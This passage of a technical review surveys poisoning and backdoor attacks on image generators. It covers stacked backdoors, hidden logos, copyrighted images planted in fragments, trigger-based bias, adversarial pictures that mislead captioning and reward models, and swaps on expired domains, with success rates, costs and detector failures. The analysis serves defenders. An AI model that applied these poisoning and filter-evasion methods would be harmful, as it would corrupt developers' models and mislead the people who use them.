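Chen and Zhu also report drift in a model poisoned with 100 mislabelled pairs, which they describe as a reproduction of Nightshade. Developers usually freeze the text encoder, but a frozen encoder can't drift, so Chen and Zhu must have trained theirs on the mislabelled pairs.

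### Several backdoors in one model

People often download a model, modify it and share the result, so one file can accumulate backdoors from attackers who don't know about each other. *Awakening the Hydra* reports that these backdoors can interfere with each other, based on tests with eight simulated attackers who all used the same method.

EvilEdit's performance declined most as the number of changed concepts grew. Its success rate fell from 78.3 per cent with 50 concepts to 25.8 per cent with 500, and accuracy on ordinary prompts, as judged by people, fell from 60 to 22 per cent. Each edit changes matrices that all words share, so it can undo part of an earlier edit and alter words that nobody targeted. The attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* declined less, with success falling from 74 to 63 per cent and accuracy on ordinary prompts from 91 to 81 per cent.

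This interference gives users little protection, because the model has become bad at ordinary prompts by the time the backdoors stop working. Attackers can also avoid most of it. Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Hydra to avoid implosion. It chooses rare trigger words that disturb other concepts as little as possible and trains the model to ignore a trigger that appears with the wrong concept.

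Hydra's backdoors also survived later attacks by other methods. After five different attacks, Hydra's success rate fell only from 98.8 to 89.2 per cent.

Attention-based detectors did badly against Hydra. On prompts from LAION, T2IShield's two tests had F1 scores of 8 and 17 per cent, and the two versions of Dynamic Attention Analysis scored 31 and 20 per cent. Like EvilEdit, Hydra changes one object and leaves the rest of the scene alone, so the trigger doesn't have to take over the other words' attention maps. Xu and colleagues designed their word-level test for this kind of backdoor, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying it on Hydra.

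## Logos and copyrighted images planted without a false caption

A caption can be true and still leave out most of what its picture shows. "A backpack on a sunny hill" doesn't mention the small logo on the backpack. If the same logo appears in many training pictures and no caption mentions it, an image generator can learn to add it even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. An attacker can therefore plant a logo without false captions or faint pixel changes like Nightshade's.

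### How a model learns what captions omit

The training loss is a squared error, and the prediction that minimises a squared error is an average. For a noisy latent $z_t$ with the caption $y$, the best possible prediction is

$$\epsilon^*(z_t,t,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\mid z_t,t,y\big]$$

This is the average noise over all training pictures that fit both the latent and the caption. A network that learned it perfectly would generate pictures in the same proportions as they appear in its training set.

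Suppose 300 of 1,000 training pictures contain a red logo. If their captions mention it, a prompt without the word "logo" matches the other 700 pictures, and the model leaves the logo out. If no caption mentions it, the text doesn't indicate which pictures have it, so the model should draw the logo in about 30 per cent of its pictures, whatever the prompt.

Cross-attention can pass corrections only through the words in the caption. When the logo appears in all kinds of pictures, the words vary and each receives a small part of the correction, though the layers that receive no text can also learn the logo. If the logo appears only on backpacks, most of the correction through the text probably goes to "backpack", the one word those captions share.

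In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy shaped like the poop emoji. The pictures showed the toy in many places and styles, but their captions never described it. The model then put the toy into every test picture, including one for the prompt "a cozy campfire scene".

### The Silent Branding experiments

In the attack, a company that wants exposure for its logo adds it to pictures in an attractive dataset, leaves the captions unchanged, and shares the dataset on a site such as Hugging Face. Someone else then downloads the dataset and trains a model on it.

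Jang and colleagues tested this on 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney and on a set of 78 tarot cards, which people use to teach a model the cards' style. An image-editing model placed each logo where it looked natural and matched it to the picture's style. The main results cover eight invented logos, which could not have been in SDXL's training data.

They trained SDXL through a small add-on to its weights, with 20 passes over the Midjourney pictures and 50 over the tarot cards. They then generated 100 pictures from new prompts that didn't mention a logo, and used an automatic detector to count the pictures that contained it:

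| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney set | Tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The logo appeared about half as often as in the training data. Some of the shortfall may come from logos too distorted for the detector to recognise. The detector also flagged some pictures without the logo. People who checked the flagged pictures found the logo in 85 per cent of them.

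The planted logo hardly affected other measures of quality. The CLIP score for how well pictures matched their prompts was 0.313, compared with 0.314 after training on the original Midjourney set. Similarity to the tarot style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

An attacker who targets one subject needs to poison much less than a quarter of the dataset. When only pictures of backpacks carried the logo, and these made up 5 per cent of the training set, the logo appeared in 48.5 per cent of pictures in the matching test. That is slightly more than when every picture in the set had the logo. At 1 per cent, or about 30 pictures, the rate was 8.5 per cent.

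The logo can also spread from one model to another. Jang and colleagues trained new models on unfiltered pictures from poisoned models. In the strongest of four trials, the logo appeared in 51 per cent of the first model's pictures and 43 per cent of the second's. In the weakest, it fell from 18 to 7 per cent. The logo became rarer in every trial, so it would probably fade over several generations of models unless people kept choosing pictures that contained it.

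### Finding a repeated logo

An alignment filter is almost useless here, because adding a logo to a picture of a backpack doesn't make the caption "a backpack" wrong. The logos changed a training pair's CLIP score by only about 0.008 on average, and an attacker can start with pictures that score well above the filter's threshold.

People also missed the logos. In the conference version of the paper, Jang and colleagues warned raters that some pictures were manipulated, then asked them to judge 25 poisoned pictures and 25 originals one at a time. The raters flagged between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent as manipulated, with little difference between poisoned and original pictures. They easily spotted logos pasted in at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o also detected the blended logos only slightly more often than it raised false alarms.

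Checking several pictures together works better because the logo's repetition makes it easier to spot. When GPT-4o received several pictures at once and detected the logo in one, it also detected it in later ones. This method still missed some poisoned pictures, and Jang and colleagues give examples but no detection rate. They also consider it too expensive for large datasets.

A less demanding check might be to run a logo detector over the dataset, crop out everything that looks like a logo and group the similar crops. The detector that Jang and colleagues used to count logos compares each candidate with a known reference, but its first stage looks for logos in general, so a developer could use that stage without knowing which logo to expect. Real brands' logos also recur in web data for innocent reasons, so someone would still have to decide which repeated logos were suspicious.

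An audit of the model's output can find the logo more easily than an ordinary backdoor, because the logo appears without a trigger. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 10.5 per cent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least two of 50 pictures contain the logo. But the tester has to look for repeated details across unrelated pictures. The tester would also miss a logo planted only on backpacks if no prompt included a backpack.

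The logo's stealth also creates a problem for the advertiser. Jang and colleagues cite psychological research on familiarity to argue that repeated exposure makes people like a brand, but they didn't test whether people who use a poisoned model notice the logo or think better of the company.

### Copyrighted pictures in pieces

An attacker can also plant a whole picture in a model without putting that picture in the training set. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called SilentBadDiffusion. The attacker in its scenario owns the copyright to a picture and wants the model to reproduce it, as evidence for a lawsuit against the company that trained the model.

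The method divides the picture into about five recognisable elements and puts each into new pictures with different surroundings. For a cartoon creature, one training picture might show its red eyes and another the plant on its back. Each picture's caption names the element shown, so this attack, unlike the logo attack, depends on the text. A prompt that lists all the elements then leads the model to draw them together in an image that can closely resemble the original.

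Wang and colleagues used SSCD, a network that scores how much two images share, with 0.5 as the threshold for a copy. The poisoned picture closest to its target scored about 0.44 on average, which is only narrowly below the threshold, and the threshold is only a stand-in for a court's judgement. A pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, scored 0.47. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the threshold, but by their own rule the generated picture in that pair wouldn't count as a copy.

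They updated Stable Diffusion 1.4 in separate runs for 20 target pictures in each of two settings. When poisoned pairs made up 10 per cent of the data, 33 per cent of the pictures generated from the special prompt were copies in a Pokémon dataset, and 48 per cent were copies when the targets came from Midjourney. Ordinary prompts gave pictures of about the same quality as before. Wang and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned pairs at 118 on average and added more clean ones:

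| Clean pairs | Share of poison | Generated pictures that were copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

The paper bases its claim that 0.2 per cent of poison is enough on the last row. A rate of 1.1 per cent would be useless to an advertiser, but someone preparing a lawsuit chooses the prompt and can run it hundreds of times. If every target had the same rate, 100 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one copy. But the rate is an average over 20 targets, so a few pictures that are easy to reproduce may account for most of the copies.

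Clean data weakens this attack much more than it weakened the language model backdoors of Souly and colleagues, probably because phrases such as "red eyes" also appear in clean captions, paired with other pictures. Doubling the clean pairs from 30,000 to 60,000 cut the copying rate to a quarter, a steeper drop than the fall in the poison's share of the data.

An alignment filter wouldn't catch these pairs, since each caption describes its picture. Comparing whole training pictures with the protected work is also unreliable, because the method discards any that resemble it too closely. Searching for repeated fragments looks more promising, because with 118 pictures and about five elements, each element appears nearly unchanged in about 24 pictures. Wang and colleagues show that the poisoned pictures blend into the dataset when each picture is represented as a whole, but a search for fragments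 might still find them.

A developer could also compare the model's output with a collection of protected works before showing it to users. This works for famous characters, but an attacker can choose an obscure picture that isn't in the collection.

*ME* (2025), a follow-up to SilentBadDiffusion, refined the attack and reports better results on two further datasets, especially under difficult conditions.

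### Are stronger models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues argue that better models are more vulnerable because they are better at combining the elements of a prompt. Their evidence is a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion with 10 per cent of the data poisoned:

| Version | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
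| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

The rise from 1.1 to 1.3 is large and appears in both settings. The later differences are at most three percentage points and, with only 20 targets, could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues still interpret the small drop at 1.5 as support, because an outside evaluation had rated 1.5 slightly below 1.4.

These versions test the claim only narrowly, because they share one architecture and one text encoder and differ mainly in how much further training they had and on which pictures. The experiment can't separate skill at combining elements from other effects of that training. The CompVis model card lists 1.3 as the first version trained with some captions left out, which improves classifier-free guidance, and the copying rate in the Pokémon test more than doubled at that same version. Stronger guidance might make a model follow the attacker's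 list of elements more closely without making it better at combining them.

Silent Branding gives a rough comparison across more varied models. On the Midjourney set, the logo appeared in 28 per cent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45 per cent from SDXL and 24 per cent from FLUX, the newest of the three. Jang and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures because their architectures and image sizes differ. Adding a logo also doesn't require combining a list of elements. Still, the results don't suggest that better models are generally easier to poison. Testing Wang and colleagues' claim properly would require running the same attack on models of different quality and separately measuring how well each combines elements.

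### Planted social bias

The same kind of omission can change how a model depicts people. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, 2024) made Stable Diffusion draw a bald president in a red tie when a prompt contained both "president" and "writing". The training pictures showed the baldness and the red tie, but the captions mentioned only a president who was writing. Later papers call the attack B², after the 2025 version's title, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*.

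If a caption said "bald president", the word "bald" would already account for the man's head, so training would do little to change what the model associates with "president". When "bald" is left out, training has to link the baldness to the remaining words. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes removing the bias phrase from captions to strengthen the link between the trigger and the bias.

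This attack does have a trigger, but it is two ordinary words that people may use together by accident. For each bias, Naseh and colleagues used 400 poisoned image-caption pairs. They added 400 clean pairs for each trigger word on its own, so that the image model would learn to show the bias only when both words appeared. They then generated 20 pictures for each of 300 varied prompts and used a vision-language model to check for the bias. On 500 pictures, its results matched people's judgements 90 to 98 per cent of the time.

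| Words in the prompt | Planted feature | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

These increases vary more than the four- to eightfold range given in the abstract. The share of old people rose only 1.6-fold, because the clean model already generated them often. Pictures matched their prompts about as well as before, so a user who asks for a doctor reading a book still gets one and has no reason to complain.

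So that the pairs would pass an alignment filter, Naseh and colleagues discarded any with a CLIP score below 0.3, a slightly stricter limit than LAION-5B's for English pairs. About 78 per cent passed. In the paper's text, this check comes after the bias phrase is removed, but in its algorithm the check comes first. If the algorithm's order is correct, some final captions might score below 0.3. The poisoned pairs cost less than $20 to make.

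Detecting an unknown bias is harder than confirming a suspected one. *AutoDebias* (2025), which proposes a defence against planted bias, reports that the detector OpenBias performed poorly on this attack because it is designed for biases that arise naturally. Yet some of the planted biases also appeared when a prompt contained only one trigger word. For "professor" without "cinematic", the share of women rose from 15 to 60 per cent. A routine check of gender across professions would reveal that change, though it wouldn't show that someone had caused it deliberately. The share of images with a top hat rose much less, from 8 to 13 per cent for "Einstein" alone, and few testers would check for hats.

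Developers can run the same prompts before and after an update and look for any feature that has become much more common in the images. For 20 pictures of a president writing, the clean model would produce about two with a bald man in a red tie, and the poisoned model about 13. Choosing the prompts is hard because there are far too many pairs of ordinary words to test.

### From small training sets to pretraining

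All three attacks updated an existing model and repeated the poison many times. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, models attacked with SilentBadDiffusion produced their first copy after an average of 36 to 51 passes through the data, depending on the setting. In web-scale training, a pair may appear once or not at all, so these results don't establish how many poisoned pairs an attack on pretraining would need.

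The amount of data needed is an even greater obstacle for a logo meant to appear in every kind of picture. Planting it in a quarter of the 600 million pairs in the larger LAION-Aesthetics set would take 150 million pictures, more than any advertiser could plant unnoticed. A logo limited to an uncommon product would need far fewer. Models can learn to reproduce a common mark during pretraining. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew garbled copies of the Getty Images watermark, which appears on huge numbers of stock photographs.

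Planted bias might carry over more easily, because few captions contain both trigger words. Naseh and colleagues found 1,005 captions with both "president" and "writing" in LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million pairs. If 400 poisoned pairs were added, they would make up 28 per cent of the pairs whose captions contain both words.

But a model doesn't learn each combination separately. Only one of those 1,005 pictures showed a bald president in a red tie, while 12 per cent of clean SDXL's test pictures did. The models had different training data, but a gap that large suggests SDXL also relied on pictures with other captions. Ordinary pictures of presidents giving speeches would therefore weaken the poison too.

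In update training, the bias still appeared clearly more often than in a clean model when only 400 of the 200,000 pairs were poisoned. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pairs reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Developers of most recent image generators also train the model on people's preferences between pictures, a later stage that none of these three studies included. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump for prompts about a joker, and found that training on clean preference data gradually weakened the attack. A picture of Trump is an obviously bad answer to such a prompt, so it gets a low score. Raters have no such reason to object to a small logo or a bald president, so preference training may leave both in place.

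## Attacks on the models that write captions and score images

Developers now use other AI models to prepare much of an image generator's training data. A captioning model writes the text for each training picture, and a reward model scores the generator's own pictures so that the generator learns which ones people would prefer. An attacker who causes either model to make errors can change what the generator learns without writing any false captions.

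### Why developers replace web captions

Web captions usually name the main subject of a picture but leave out the background, the colours, the number of objects and any visible text. Some hardly describe the picture at all. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues show a photograph of a bathtub whose alt text advertises a plumbing website.

OpenAI published a report with its image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023. The researchers built a captioning model by giving a language model the CLIP embedding of a picture and training it to describe the picture in detail. They then trained identical generators on the same pictures with different captions. When 95 per cent of the captions were machine-written, the generator's CLIP score rose only from 26.8 to 27.1 on ordinary web captions, but it rose much more on detailed ones.

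DALL-E 3 used the same mix, and the remaining 5 per cent of captions came from people so that the model wouldn't adapt too closely to patterns in the captioning model's output. On a test with long prompts, 81 per cent of its pictures were correct, compared with 52 per cent for DALL-E 2. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so better captions explain only part of this gap.

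Most image generators have since switched to machine-written captions, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared five captioning models on the same pictures and found that the choice of model strongly affected how well the generator followed prompts. Training on long captions also worked better than training on short ones, provided that a language model expanded each user's prompt into a paragraph. With expanded prompts, the generator scored 0.73 on a standard test after training on long captions and 0.60 after training on short ones. Without the expansion, the long-caption model scored only 0.17, because short prompts were very different from its training text.

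### What recaptioning takes away from an attacker

Recaptioning corrects most false captions. If a developer keeps 5 per cent of the original captions, as OpenAI did, 1,000 photographs of cats with the alt text "dog" contribute about 50 false pairs and 950 accurate ones in each pass through the data.

Recaptioning may also weaken attacks that rely on captions leaving something out, such as a planted logo or a bald president. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a captioning model that copies out any visible text and separately records watermarks and QR codes. But a captioning model can mention a logo only if it detects it, and GPT-4o mostly failed to detect the logos in the Silent Branding experiments.

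Recaptioning doesn't stop Nightshade, because its captions are already accurate, and the pictures still come from the web. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents an open dataset of 103.8 million pairs with machine-written captions, and 62 per cent of its pictures come from the web collections LAION and COYO. Someone who posts a picture can no longer choose its caption directly, but may still influence it, since the captioning model bases its text on the picture.

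### Making the captioning model write the false caption

In 2025, researchers tested an attack called adversarial mislabelling poison (AMP), which exploits this dependence. In a captioning model of this type, which is a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into features and a language model writes text from them. AMP changes a picture of a statue so faintly that people still see a statue, but the encoder produces features like those of a cat. The language model then writes a fluent caption about a cat.

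The trainer unknowingly creates a dirty-label pair by matching that caption with the picture of the statue. Training on enough of these pairs teaches the generator to draw statues when prompted for cats.

The AMP researchers tested three open captioning models on two large picture collections. An attack counted as successful if the caption named the false subject, left out the real one and fitted a picture of the false subject better. They also tested a version for attackers who have no access to the captioning model's weights, including on two commercial services:

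| Captioning model | With access, LAION-Aesthetics | With access, Photo-Concept-Bucket | Without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% | 81% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | not applicable | not applicable | 42% |
| Google Vertex AI | not applicable | not applicable | 45% |

LAION-Aesthetics has many pictures of one object on an empty background, which probably leaves less detail to hide the changes in. Prompting the captioning model for a longer or more careful description made almost no difference, because the features were already wrong before it generated any text.

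Images made to fool one captioning model fooled others less than 1 per cent of the time. Attackers without access to the model they want to fool instead target several public image encoders at once, assuming that the model probably uses a similar encoder. CogVLM resisted this attack best, possibly because its newer encoder differs more from the targeted ones.

Anyone can pay the commercial services to caption a picture, so an attacker can test which pictures work before posting them. The researchers reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

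### How many pictures changed a generator

To measure the effect on a generator, the researchers updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs in which they had poisoned 25 concepts. The attack success rate here is the share of generated pictures that a CLIP classifier did not recognise as the requested concept:

| Mislabelled pictures per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
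| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

With 125 pictures per concept, the attack also succeeded 94 per cent of the time on SDXL and 99 per cent on FLUX. FLUX uses joint attention, so its result is direct evidence that false pairs can poison this newer type of network too.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, AMP pictures worked better than ordinary pictures with false captions, which reached 85 per cent in the same test. The researchers suggest that the altered pixels raise the training loss and so cause larger corrections. But the advantage nearly vanished in SDXL (94 against 93 per cent) and reversed slightly in FLUX (99 against 100), so the false caption seems to account for most of the attack's success.

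These conditions favour an attacker. With 125 poisoned pictures for each of 25 concepts, a quarter of the update set was poisoned. The training schedule gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 about 100 passes over the set, far more than a web picture gets in large-scale training. The researchers also used only pictures that had already fooled the captioning model. At a mislabelling rate of 72 per cent, an attacker would need to get about 174 pictures into the set to produce 125 false captions.

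They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 AMP pictures per concept, and the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time. That figure is harder to interpret because the model made only about five passes over a fairly small set, so it would probably have failed to draw some of the concepts even without poison.

### When an alignment filter can catch the caption

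If a developer filters the scraped pairs before recaptioning them, the filter can't catch the false caption, because the captioning model hasn't written it yet. The filter compares the image of the statue with its original alt text, which can be accurate. To catch the false caption, the developer has to run the filter again after recaptioning and before the generator trains on the result.

At that later stage, the filter removed every picture made by the basic attack while wrongly discarding 5 per cent of clean pairs. At the same rate of false alarms, removing pairs with a high training loss caught only 45 per cent of the poison. A test of picture quality caught 6 per cent, and a test of caption quality caught 1 per cent because the captions were well written.

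The researchers then assumed that the attacker knew about the filter and designed the pictures to pass it. The share of pictures the filter caught fell from 100 to 6 per cent, barely better than discarding pictures at random. CLIP, like the captioning model, processes pictures with an image encoder, so an attacker can mislead both the filter and the captioning model. The filter also caught only 13 per cent of the pictures from the version of the attack without access, even though they hadn't been designed to pass it.

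Long captions cause a separate problem because the standard CLIP text encoder reads only the first 77 tokens. Aubin and colleagues found that its scores agreed poorly with people's judgements of detailed captions, and they used LongCLIP, a version that accepts longer text. A developer who filters paragraph-length captions with standard CLIP could miss false statements after the opening sentences.

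### Cleaning pictures and comparing captions

A developer can also try to remove the faint changes before captioning. Saving each picture as a compressed JPEG cut the mislabelling rate to zero with almost no drawback. When the attacker planned for compression, the rate rose to 89 per cent. Blurring and added noise held up somewhat better, with rates of 42 and 63 per cent.

Purification, which adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model remove it, was far more effective. It reduced mislabelling to 1.7 per cent even for pictures designed to survive other defences. But it damaged clean pictures so much that their captions got worse, and filtering at a normal alignment threshold would then discard more than a quarter of the training set. A generator trained on the resulting captions drew no birds for a prompt about two birds.

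Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics processor. At that speed, purifying a dataset the size of MONET would take about 1.3 million processor hours. Building MONET took about 175,000 processor hours, though on faster hardware.

Another option is to have several models caption each picture, as Nvidia does for its SANA generator, and use CLIP scores to choose among the captions. With three captioning models and the highest-scoring caption always chosen, the attack produced a false caption 99 per cent of the time. The altered pictures had been designed to score well with false captions, so the selection step favoured those captions. Choosing more randomly lowered the rate to 38 per cent, close to the one in three expected if only one of the models was fooled. Even then, the generator failed to draw the requested concept 60 per cent of the time.

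Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models for MONET because relying on one gives the captions a uniform style and makes the generator worse at unfamiliar prompts. Having several captions per picture could also help detect altered pictures. If three models describe a statue and one describes a cat, the developer can discard the picture instead of choosing a caption. This should work well when the models have different image encoders, unless one altered picture can fool them all.

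### Tuning a generator on people's preferences

After training a generator on captioned pictures, many developers tune it on preferences. People see two pictures for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each picture a score, and further training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures with high scores. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 popular image generators and found that every model with a public technical report since August 2025, including Qwen-Image and Seedream 4.0, used some form of this training.

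The reward model's training loss for one comparison is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big)$$

- $p$ is the prompt, $x_w$ is the picture people preferred and $x_l$ is the one they rejected.
- $r$ is the score the reward model gives a picture for that prompt.
- $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

If the preferred picture scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 2.13. The loss doesn't account for why people preferred a picture, so if the winning pictures for "fruit" all share some feature, raising the score for that feature lowers the loss, whether or not people chose the pictures because of it.

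Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the generator directly to make it more likely to produce the preferred picture and less likely to produce the rejected one. This is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### How BadReward uses honest votes

Duan and colleagues' BadReward attack poisons these comparisons. Suppose the attacker wants every request for fruit to produce strawberries. The attacker submits two pictures of other fruit for people to compare, one attractive and one poor. Faint changes to the attractive picture make an image encoder represent it as strawberries. People choose that picture because it looks better, and their choice trains the reward model to give strawberries a high score.

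In a blind test with 120 pairs, people preferred the altered picture 92 per cent of the time and flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the altered pictures as odd. Duan and colleagues then added roughly 900 poisoned pairs to a public set of 44,900 comparisons, a rate of 2 per cent. Without poison, the reward models mostly did not score pictures with the planted features much higher, and they gave lower scores to pictures of accidents that showed blood. After poisoning, they scored the picture with the planted feature higher in 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons.

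The next table shows how often the tuned generators drew the planted feature, as judged by a majority of three vision-language models. In the columns marked "reward", the generator learned from a poisoned reward model:

| Prompt word and planted feature | SDXL before | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, reward | SD 3.5 before | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident: blood | 3% | 52% | 61% | 5% | 41% | 93% |
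| Attractive lady: black skin | 2% | 88% | 52% | 2% | 88% | 68% |
| CEO: bald | 5% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| Fruit: strawberry | 9% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| Cat: anime style | 4% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 16% | 2% |
| Old: eyeglasses | 27% | 97% | 84% | 8% | 92% | 88% |

On ordinary prompts, scores for prompt-following and appeal changed by less than 1 per cent.

The attack failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style, probably because of the training method. The generator draws a small group of pictures for each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before tuning, about 5 per cent of pictures of accidents contained blood, so roughly one in six groups of four had at least one such picture to reinforce. None of the 256 test pictures of cats was in anime style, so training probably had no anime cats to reinforce.

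Duan and colleagues write that BadReward beat the stronger of two earlier attacks, Nightshade and B², in 7 of 12 cases, using the better of two tuning methods in each case. When each tuning method is counted separately, BadReward won 8 of 24. It is therefore roughly comparable to poisoning the captioned pictures, though it can be added at a stage that tends to weaken earlier poison.

### Defences and access

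Six statistical tests of the preference data detected fewer than 7 per cent of the poisoned pairs when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of clean ones. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent, the best test detected 24 per cent of the poisoned pairs. Asking people to judge the pairs again doesn't help, because they would mostly make the same choice.

Safety filters on the finished pictures work only if they cover the planted feature. A filter called Q16 stopped 149 of 159 pictures with blood, but it rejected three quarters of all accident pictures. Q16 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked few pictures with the other planted features, because things like a bald man or a bowl of strawberries are harmless.

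The strongest protection is that an outsider may have no way to submit pairs. Preference data often consists of pictures that the developer or a contractor generated, so posting pictures online isn't enough. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker can contribute to a crowdsourced comparison project and knows which open image encoder the reward model uses. They didn't test pipelines in which an AI judge replaces the people. Such a judge might detect the strawberries and reject the picture for not matching the prompt, or it might make an error that helps the attacker.

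Language models can sometimes avoid this risk. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule checks the answers, as in mathematics, there are no preference labels to poison. No simple rule can decide which of two pictures looks better, so image generators tuned with the same kind of algorithm usually still depend on a learned reward model.

### When one model prepares another model's data

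AMP and BadReward both succeed because an image encoder can represent a picture as something different from what a person sees in it. Adding more automatic checks helps little if they all use similar encoders, because a picture that misleads one check has a good chance of passing the others. Developers may use CLIP or a similar encoder to filter the pairs, choose among captions, serve as the base of the reward model and score the finished generator. They therefore need checks that use unrelated encoders, as well as some human review.

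A false caption in a public dataset also reaches every generator trained on that dataset. To repair the dataset, its maintainers have to know which model wrote each caption and run a better model over the affected pictures. Redoing the whole dataset would take a lot of computing time. Recaptioning took about 138,000 processor hours for MONET, 79 per cent of the total.

The AMP tests used older open captioning models than developers use now, but newer research suggests the weakness may remain. *CaptionFool* (2026) presents a single alteration meant to mislead a captioning model on any picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues) shows that slightly altered pictures can make vision-language models give confident answers about the wrong image.

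An attacker could also poison the captioning model. *Shadowcast* does this using normal-looking training pictures with matching text, and can make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. *DPOison-VL* (2026) targets the preference data for vision-language models and tests the attack on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Zeng and colleagues used a larger Qwen3-VL model to caption all 168 million pictures in their main experiments. If a captioning model learned a false name for one subject, it could mislabel every picture of that subject in such a dataset, including those the attacker had never touched. Comparing the captions with those of an independently trained model could reveal the error, but cleaning the pictures wouldn't help.

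## Expired web domains and the integrity of LAION-style image lists

An attacker usually has to post poisoned pictures online and hope that a scraper collects them for a training set. Buying an expired web domain avoids this uncertainty, because public lists of training images may already link to it. Lists such as LAION-5B contain links and captions but no images, so developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. If a domain has changed hands by then, its new owner decides which picture is paired with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who later download the images see different pictures at the same address.

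### How the swap works

Suppose a pet shop's website has a photograph of a dog with the alt text "a dog on grass", and LAION adds the image's link and caption to its list. The shop later closes and stops paying for its domain name. Domain names are rented, so once this one expires, anyone can register it and put a picture of a cat at the old address. Anyone who downloads that entry afterwards gets the cat picture with the caption "a dog on grass".

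An attacker who buys expired domains can't edit the list's captions or add links to it. But the list is public, so the attacker can search its captions for a word and buy the expired domains that hosted the matching pictures.

LAION's alignment filter does not protect against images replaced by someone who buys an expired domain, because it compared each caption with the original image. An obviously mismatched pair that the filter would have rejected can therefore enter the training set, unless the developer filters the images again after downloading them.

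Recaptioning the pictures after the download also defeats a crude swap, but new captions don't help if the maintainer of the list wrote them before publishing it. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a release of machine-written captions for about 490 million images. The release contains no images, so people who train on it have to get the pictures elsewhere. If someone swapped a picture after it was captioned, the new picture would come with a detailed description of the old one.

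Fixed captions also limit what an attacker can teach a model. The owner of a domain can't add a backdoor trigger, such as an invisible character, to a caption and has to use phrases already on the list.

### What the domains cost

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten public datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those that speculators already owned. The table shows five of the ten datasets. LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B, and PubFig is a set of celebrity faces from 2010.

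| List | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Expired domains hosted about 2.9 million of the pictures in LAION-400M. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the list, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year by buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar.

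Older lists generally had more expired domains, but new lists can have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the domains collected earliest had lapsed before publication.

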